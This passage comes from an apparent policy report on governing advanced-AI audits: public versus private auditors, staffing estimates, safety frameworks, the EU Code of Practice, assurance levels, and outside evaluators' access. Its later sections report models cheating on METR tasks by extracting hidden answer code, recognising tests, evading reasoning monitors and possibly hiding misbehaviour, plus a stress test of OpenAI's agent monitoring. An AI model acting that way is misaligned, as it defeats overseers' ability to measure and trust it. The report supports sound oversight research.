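| Nuclear cybersecurity | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 2.75 | All three | Operators help to write the standard and collect evidence |
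| Aircraft | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.25 | All three | Others collect some evidence |
| Medical software | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 2.50 | All three | Others collect some evidence |
| Online platforms (EU) | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1.75 | All three | Others collect much of the evidence |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | Two | Contractors and private assessors |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.25 | Writing the standard | Independent outside auditors |
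| Radio equipment | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.50 | Writing the standard | Private laboratories and certifiers |
| Company accounts | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.50 | Writing the standard | Companies and auditors they choose |
| Securities ratings | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.50 | Writing the standard | Companies and auditors they choose |

The rank correlation between the average score on all the factors and the ranking by state involvement is about 0.94, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. It rises to 0.98 if the last three regimes count as tied, which is reasonable because the study barely distinguishes their arrangements.

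Stein and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Where an error could be disastrous, an auditor that the company neither chooses nor pays is worth having, even if that auditor is slow and hard to expand. A concentrated market makes this more practical because there are fewer companies to audit. Radio equipment is at the other extreme. There are too many different devices for the FCC to test them all, and private laboratories can make the standard measurements.

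### A three-step decision rule

The study turns this explanation into a rule for deciding who should do an audit.

The rule starts with criticality, the combined level of potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, cost of verification and sensitivity of the information. If criticality is high, a public body or an auditor it appoints must do the audit. The company may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

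Policymakers next consider efficiency: how many audits they need, how rare the necessary skills are, and who has the staff and access to do the work or could acquire them cheaply. A large number of audits favours private firms, provided the audits don't require sensitive information. Finally, policymakers choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit these needs.

The state's share of auditing can shrink as an industry matures. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity learned enough from years of access to companies' information to write more standardised guidelines and eventually leave some of the auditing to private auditors. A government could therefore audit a new technology itself at first, then hand over the routine parts once it understood them.

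### What the rule recommends for AI

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, require grey-box or white-box access, and involve sensitive information. Officials could work in a joint team with senior staff from the developer and government-appointed outside experts. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so even a slow public body might be able to handle the number of tests.

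Private auditors would do governance audits, most security audits and simpler black-box tests such as benchmarks. Auditors in other industries already know how to do much of this work, and a leak from most of it wouldn't reveal anything dangerous. The public body would accredit these auditors and set quality standards, with consequences for bad work. It would also need access to the auditors' files to check their judgements and learn from them.

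Some important tests have features of both groups. The first section's 200 questions about growing a virus need only black-box access, which suggests a private auditor could run them. But they concern a critical risk, and the questions are sensitive because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. By the study's reasoning about criticality, a public body should probably control this test, even though it is technically simple.

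The recommendation also depends on how dangerous AI is, which the study leaves open. Its appendix rates the potential harm from AI as either low or high, depending on how the industry develops. It rates the sensitivity of the information as low but possibly high, and the skills as high but possibly medium. It rates public attention as medium, although the main text calls it high. With the appendix's ratings, AI could average from 1.50, the same as radio equipment, to 2.75, the same as nuclear cybersecurity, on the four factors in the table of regimes.

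Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement "if policymakers agree" with their assessment of the risks. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger could accept their whole comparison with other industries and still leave the audits to private firms. The comparison is more useful to people who already agree that some AI risks are severe but disagree about who should check them.

### How well the pattern holds up

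The same researchers scored the factors and ranked the state's involvement, and they could see one while deciding on the other. They could easily have judged doubtful cases the way the theory predicts without meaning to. They also call their boundaries between low, medium and high somewhat arbitrary.

Some of the study's ratings don't follow its stated rules. It uses an accident involving dangerous goods as the stand-in for harm from medical software, though the two have little to do with each other. The National Risk Register gives that accident the same limited impact and 1–5% likelihood as public disorder, the stand-in for online platforms, yet the study rates the harm from medical software as high and the harm from platforms as low. The study also gives radio equipment a high rating for sensitive information and justifies it by referring to aircraft electronics, while its main text says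 that audits of radio equipment involve less sensitive information. Its summary of scores counts only six factors for nuclear power, securities ratings and online platforms.

The stand-ins have problems too. The search for news about "cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million results, 860 times as many as the 50,000 for "cybersecurity power grid". People may worry more about nuclear plants, but probably not by that much, and the two searches spell cybersecurity differently. The study treats a long set of ISO standards as a sign of uncertainty, but an industry may have long standards because engineers understand its risks well. Secrecy rules are also a doubtful stand-in because governments write them, and a government that is closely involved in an industry may classify more of its information. State involvement would then be raising the score, rather than the other way round.

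These faults have a fairly small effect on the overall correlation. It is about 0.88 on the four factors in the table, and falls to 0.83 if medical software gets a low rating for harm. But most of this correlation comes from the regimes at the extremes. Among the five regimes between nuclear power and the bottom three, the correlation on the same four factors is only about 0.31. The order of these five therefore depends heavily on the other three factors, uncertainty, cost of verification and market concentration.

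The ranking of state involvement is also debatable. It puts online platforms among the regimes in which a public body does all three steps, even though outside firms do their regular audits, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out. Moving platforms below the power grid would raise the four-factor correlation to 0.94, so the apparent mistake weakened the study's case. The ranking puts aviation second, although manufacturers' employees do most of the certification work. The study records whether the state takes part in a step, but little about how much of the work it does.

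Medical devices are a stronger counterexample. The study briefly compared the American regimes with their European and British counterparts and found no major differences. But the FDA judges new pacemakers in the United States, and private notified bodies judge them in the EU. A pacemaker is equally dangerous and hard to test in both places, so its risk can't explain the difference.

Recent American policy also shows how much politics can matter. The Defense Department suspended compulsory outside assessments of its contractors in 2026, although the contractors' information was no less sensitive than before. The NRC is handing mock attacks over to plant operators, which fits the idea that a mature industry needs less direct auditing, but it is doing so under a presidential order to reduce burdens. Stein and colleagues accept that political history shapes these regimes. Their factors describe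 some of the pressures on a government but don't determine what it will do.

The study doesn't measure whether any of the audits work, which is its largest gap. It assumes, following a theory of the economist Claude Ménard, that governance works well when the type of organisation suits the conditions. If most governments had divided the roles badly, the comparison would reproduce their mistakes. Its two most state-run regimes, nuclear power and aviation, have good safety records overall, but they also had serious failures at Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX. In both cases the regulator lacked information that the company had, so the failures are at least as much a reason for better evidence as for less state involvement. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence on independence, because it checked whether auditors told the truth. But all its auditors were private, so it can't show when a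 government should do the audit itself.

### Where "hundreds of staff" comes from

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in an economy as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. They counted the staff who do or oversee audits at several American regulators, divided by the revenue of the industry each one regulates, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the revenue of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The table repeats the calculation and adds a hypothetical $100 billion industry, because AI revenue has grown rapidly since 2024.

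| Regulated activity | Public staff counted | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | AI staff at $25 billion | AI staff at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 28.92 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 340 | 1,358 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 164 | 654 |
| Radio equipment | 8 | 0.24 | 6 | 24 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |
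| Company accounts | 2 | 0.01 | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

"Hundreds" is therefore roughly the middle of this range, for a government that thinks AI resembles aviation or medical devices. For a $100 billion industry, the same comparison gives between about 650 and 2,900. But a developer that earns four times as much from the same model doesn't need four times as many safety tests. The number of new models and the number of dangers to test for are better guides to the amount of work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) partly acknowledge this when they say that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits. The August 2025 revision of their study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, still gives the estimate as hundreds.

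The nuclear figure contains an error. The study lists 36 staff and revenue of $0.36 billion, or 100 staff per billion dollars, but it gives the ratio as 66.67, which would be correct for 24 staff. Correcting the ratio raises the estimate for AI from 1,667 staff to 2,500. The 36 consist of 12 people each for cybersecurity, mock attacks and fitness for duty, a programme that includes drug and alcohol testing. If only the cybersecurity staff count, the estimate drops to 833. The figure of 12 is itself an assumption, because the study divided a larger NRC budget line evenly among the duties it covers.

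A bigger problem is that the study's $0.36 billion for nuclear power is an estimate of what American plants spend on cybersecurity products, while its $25 billion for AI is the whole industry's revenue. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth about $31 billion at an assumed wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Dividing the same 36 staff by this revenue gives 1.2 per $1 billion, which implies about 29 staff for AI instead of 2,500.

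Other rows have similar problems. The figure for radio equipment is American staff divided by worldwide revenue. Using only the American share of revenue would raise the estimate for AI from six people to about 21. The row for company accounts includes two people at the SEC but leaves out the PCAOB's inspectors. Including 500 of them would raise the estimate from less than one person to about 86. The power grid row includes FERC's staff but not the staff of the regional bodies that carry out most of the audits.

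### A count from the tests themselves

The study's survey of 11 AI auditing experts avoids the problem with revenue. Three worked at AI developers, three at regulators, two at universities and three at non-profits. They gave estimates for auditing one new model or major update, assuming the risks prove serious.

| Part of the model audit | People needed for one month |
|---|---|
| Attacks by specialists in weapons and similar dangers | 10–100 |
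| Tests with extra tools, for example of whether a model can copy itself or deceive | 10–100 |
| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 |
| Studies of effects on society | 10–100 |
| Judging the results | 3–20 |
| Project management | 2–5 |
| Total | 45–425 |

Dividing by 12 gives about 4 to 35 person-years per model. If developers released ten such models a year, a public body would need roughly 38 to 354 people to do all of this itself. The work on benchmarks, governance and cybersecurity would add relatively little. The range is probably too wide, since the estimates are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once. Auditors might also save time by reusing tests from one model to the next.

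This calculation supports an estimate of tens to hundreds of people, depending on what the government audits and how thoroughly. It would need about half as many staff if it left studies of users and society to universities and private firms, and many more if it wanted a full audit of every minor update. The study also recommends keeping some spare capacity, or a pool of accredited outside experts, because several companies may release new models at the same time.

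### Public AI bodies today

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies of its kind, had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If all of them only tested models, they could audit between three and 27 models a year on the experts' figures. The real number would be lower, because the institute also studies how to measure and reduce AI risks. In 2024 the European Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts.

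Raising these numbers to several hundred wouldn't be especially expensive. According to the study, a deep-learning engineer earns up to $182,000 a year, so 500 of them would cost about $91 million in salaries. That is a quarter of the PCAOB's 2026 budget and less than 0.4% of the study's $25 billion estimate of the AI industry's earnings. Computing power and offices would cost extra, and industry fees could cover part of the total, as they do at the FDA.

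Recruitment is likely to be harder. The best AI researchers can earn far more than the average engineer, and a government also has to offer them interesting work and reasonably fast decisions. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly for this reason, but they think the American and British institutes do valuable tests, and they want public oversight of the private auditors, as in financial auditing. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a related "technical deficit", in which legislatures and regulators can't turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. It also warns of a "democratic deficit" if industry writes the technical standards, because these contain choices about values that the public should control. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer that such rules would cover.

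Stein and colleagues reply that public bodies such as the FDA have often built up the necessary skills despite competition from private employers, particularly when the public cared about the risk. Doing some audits itself may also help an agency recruit, since specialists are more likely to join one that tests models than one that only supervises private auditors.

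## Who writes the standards for advanced AI

Government inspectors need a standard to check AI developers against. An auditor can choose among several, written by very different authors.

| Standard | Main authors | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety framework | The developer | California and New York require large developers to publish one and follow it |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Voluntary, but signing is one way to show compliance with EU law |
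| Formal technical standards | Committees of national, European and international standards bodies | Voluntary, though some European standards can create a presumption of compliance |
| Standards for the audit itself | Evaluators and researchers | Little so far |

### Promises that developers write for themselves

In 2023, AI developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which risks they test for and what they do about them. *California SB 53* (2025) requires companies to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping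 with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or escaping human control.

The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards follow, and how it uses outside assessors. The law itself sets no thresholds. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same list of requirements. The state is expected to enforce it from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill with the revised text, calls for the description "in detail". The bill also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

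An auditor who uses such a framework as the standard can confirm only that the company kept its promises. Suppose one developer promises to run the 200 virus questions from the first section before every release, and to add safeguards if the model answers 60% of them correctly. Another promises only to "consider biological risks". The first developer breaks the law if it skips the test once, while the second can satisfy an auditor with the minutes of a meeting about those risks. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, although customers and journalists can compare the published frameworks.

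The developer can also rewrite the promise. California requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve them. As the law is worded, a developer whose model scores 65% could raise its threshold to 75%, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. Outsiders might notice the change sooner, because the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release.

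Both states also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines are small. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the framework duty covers. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, down from $30 million in its original law.

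### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic kept that commitment, at least for the levels the policy defined.

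Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade in public. An auditor can check whether Anthropic published the grades, but missing a goal no longer breaks a commitment.

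Anthropic's reasons deserve some weight. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't easily show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company alone, and a promise that a company expects to break is a poor standard. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which calls the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". The old policy also left the higher levels largely undefined, so an auditor would have had little to check there.

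In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders nevertheless believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises. How easily Anthropic changed the policy matters more for auditing than why it did so. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, less than five months later. Some of these may be improvements or minor corrections, but an auditor whose check takes several months could start under one version and finish under another.

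The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review a version with few or no redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models didn't yet require this review.

Auditors also need to know which document they are auditing. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through other documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. An audit finding that Anthropic complied with the framework would not show that it had followed the better-known scaling policy.

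### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission, which had appointed the experts, published the code in July 2025. Nine of the experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired or vice-chaired the groups responsible for the safety and security chapter.

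That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also relies on a framework that each developer writes, but gives developers less freedom than California does. The developer must divide each risk into tiers, justify which tiers it considers acceptable, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have already reached. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could object to one that lags behind the rest of the industry. At least once a year, the developer must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has complied with it. The developer must also give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of adopting it.

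The Code also covers more than the two American laws. Brundage and colleagues judge that it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They find that the American laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour and leave out social harms.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's central requirement on outside assessment, that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the developer's own. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if the model is comparable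 to one already proven safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could apply often because so few organisations can test these models, depending on what the AI Office accepts as reasonable.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance, and signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By April 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not among the signatories. The AI Act also binds developers that don't sign, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

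Industry influenced the Code. Members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed the last-minute removal of public transparency measures and weaker rules on assessing risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Brando Benifei, one of the members, said that developers had "obtained important concessions". Even so, a developer can't rewrite the Code on its own, as it can with its own framework.

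### What the standards committees have produced

Formal standards usually take longer, because committees have to agree on them. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their committee missed the April 2025 deadline. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation in October 2025. That month the two bodies shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

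A company that follows one of these standards, once the Commission has formally accepted it, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. Signing the Code brings a weaker benefit. But the Commission's request did not cover the most advanced general-purpose models, for which the Code is a substitute until a European standard exists.

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, have moved faster on a narrower subject. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, and private certifiers already check companies against it. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for AI risks and how the company corrects problems. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so certifiers audit a company's governance, and a certificate gives little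 information about the model.

In the United States, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. NIST issued draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models in 2024 and again in January 2025, and a draft on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. NIST's staff write these documents and then take public comments, whereas ISO and the European bodies work through national delegations of volunteer experts.

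The volunteers' employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Engineers from industry also help to write aviation's software standard, but the FAA has decades of experience to draw on when judging their text, much more than regulators of advanced AI have.

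Formal standards may still reach developers indirectly, because California and New York both require a company's safety framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. So far, those standards contain little detail. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no generally accepted and sufficiently specific criteria existed for auditing the most advanced AI.

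### Four levels of assurance

An audit also needs a standard for its own thoroughness. Two auditors may both report finding no serious problem, even though one spent three weeks testing a single model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit's conclusion. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

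| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | It found no glaring problem in this system | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some internals of the main systems, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is deceiving it | The company tested as it claims and followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
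| 3, high | All models, training data and decisions, for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat | The company complies even if it is trying hard to cheat | Several million a year |

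If a developer claims its new model can't help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, a level 1 auditor puts its own questions to the model with the safety filters switched off and reads the model's written reasoning. The auditor would catch an ability that ordinary tests reveal, but would probably miss one that takes great skill to bring out. It also wouldn't know whether the company uses a more capable model internally. Some other industries would not count such a short check as an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept it as a starting point because it is better than self-assessment and auditors can do it now.

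A level 2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns some of the developer's tests to check whether the developer reported only favourable results. It also looks for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and compares the model it tested with the one on sale. It interviews staff and reads decision records, and so can discover that a manager waived a safety check that the written policy requires. The auditor could still miss a problem in a department it didn't sample, or a model the developer trained in secret.

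To rule out a secret model, a level 3 auditor tracks all the company's computing power and checks that the known training runs account for it. The auditor can examine any of the company's decisions, and the certificate it issues expires automatically when something important changes. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the full reports. For a reader who thinks the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors, level 3 is still not reliable enough when the stakes are very high.

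Level 4 is meant for that reader. Brundage and colleagues borrow it from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several independent teams would arrive at short notice, test samples of the chips to destruction to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computers.

Nobody can yet do the upper two levels properly. Both depend on reliable records of what each chip computed, and the methods for producing and checking such records are immature. Outsiders with full access could also leak or steal the model. A sealed computing environment might prevent this by letting auditors run tests without being able to copy the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Companies also change their models constantly, and experts disagree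 on how large a change should invalidate a certificate. Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. The levels describe how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusion. A higher level doesn't make the underlying standard stricter. A level 2 audit of the developer that promised to "consider biological risks" would provide strong evidence only that it had considered them.

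### Evaluators' rules and a board to oversee them

Evaluators have started to write rules for their own conduct. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, produced AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators' payment must not depend on the result. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and must be free to choose their own methods. Their reports should state who did the work, what access they had, and any limits on what they could publish. These rules don't guarantee that a test is good, but they help readers see when it was restricted.

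In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of such standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and the same access as a developer's own safety staff. They also want each developer to give several evaluation groups access, which would make it harder for the developer to rely on one friendly firm.

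Evaluators have an interest in rules that require deep and repeated evaluation. Several people who helped write the assurance levels work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and three helped draft the safety chapter of the EU's Code. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a reason for someone else to have the final say on the rules.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a growing number of inconsistent standards could do harm, and that a permanent board should keep auditing methods up to date as the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write the standards, subject to government approval, and could repeat an audit to see whether a second team reached the same conclusion. It could also fine auditors or withdraw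 their accreditation. To protect it from capture, they would fill much of its board with people from outside the AI and auditing industries and let several governments appoint members.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on standards for private bodies that check AI developers. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

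### Fixed rules or broad goals

A standard can prescribe a specific test and pass mark, or state a goal and leave the method open. The EU's Code moved towards goals over successive drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped numerical performance indicators. The final version cut further detail on what a framework must contain, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

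The best argument for broad goals is that fixed rules go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model is advanced enough for the strictest duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs assumed that these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Developers could also game fixed tests by training a model to fail the prescribed questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact.

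The best argument for fixed rules is that an auditor can prove a company broke one. Auditors of online platforms, for example, found breaches of precise duties far more often than of vague ones. Vague standards also make it easier for auditors to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues also worry that companies will shop for a favourable opinion if standards are too flexible, and that audits will become box-ticking if standards are too rigid.

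They would fix the goals and let the methods change, though some methods can safely be fixed too. A rule that evaluators must test a version of the model without safety filters, or that a developer may not see the evaluators' questions in advance, will probably still make sense after several generations of models. The questions and pass marks need frequent revision, and it matters who revises them. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The power grid's network-monitoring standard took years, whereas Anthropic can change its policy in weeks because it needs no one else's agreement. A standards board would have to move at closer to Anthropic's speed without letting the audited companies control the text.

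## Who collects evidence inside AI companies

An AI developer holds most of the evidence an auditor would want, including unreleased models, training records and logs of what its AI agents (models that work largely on their own) do inside the company. Outsiders usually see it only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. By late November, Anthropic had given one organisation nearly that much access, while OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements.

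### The developer's own tests

The developer does much of the testing itself, and its staff can in principle see everything. It chooses the tests, pays for them, judges the results and decides what to publish. It reports the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains how the company tests alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Staff run fixed tests for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as bypassing an explicit ban or misleading a user about an obstacle. They also monitor models in training and in real use, and have AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour.

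OpenAI accepts that each method has limits. For example, a model may recognise a fixed test and change its behaviour. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

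Developers do publish unflattering results. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI itself decided that the model had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and released it with extra safeguards. OpenAI published these results, but readers can't know what else it found.

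The same limitation applies to incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which its researchers report misaligned behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. At the same time it disclosed six incidents, including one from about 11 months earlier, in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure.

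### Evaluators under contract

Developers also let selected outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the purpose is to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The outsiders bring their own tests, but the developer decides which models and documents they see.

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

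METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

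METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it considers this kind of work an excellent step forward.

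Some contracts cover more than a single model. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Evidence about internal use matters because an AI agent can do harm inside a company long before the company sells it.

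Evaluators also need to hide their test prompts from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff describing a form of testing in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts makes the score harder to manipulate, but the evaluator still learns nothing about how the company trains and monitors its models.

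METR explains why that wider view is becoming necessary. It found OpenAI's reports of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because they showed that the company could detect such behaviour. If OpenAI reports less misbehaviour by a later model, that model may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. Suppose OpenAI's monitors record 40 incidents with one model and ten with the next. If the monitors caught 80% of incidents with the first model but only 20% with the second, each model was actually responsible for 50. An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't measure how many incidents the monitors miss, so someone has to test the monitors from inside the company.

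### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, collected evidence inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to METR, each sent one researcher to stress-test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

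METR and Redwood found gaps in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. On 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended, they published a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

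OpenAI had a good reason to keep most of the report secret, since details of how to get past a monitor would help others do it. But that doesn't justify leaving the fixes unchecked. If the two researchers returned for a few days and repeated their attacks, they could tell the public in one sentence whether the attacks still worked. The Gujarat experiment used similar repeat checks to keep auditors honest, and here they would also test the developer's claim. The original findings are also out of date, because they cover the monitoring system as of 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review.

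### METR's office at Anthropic

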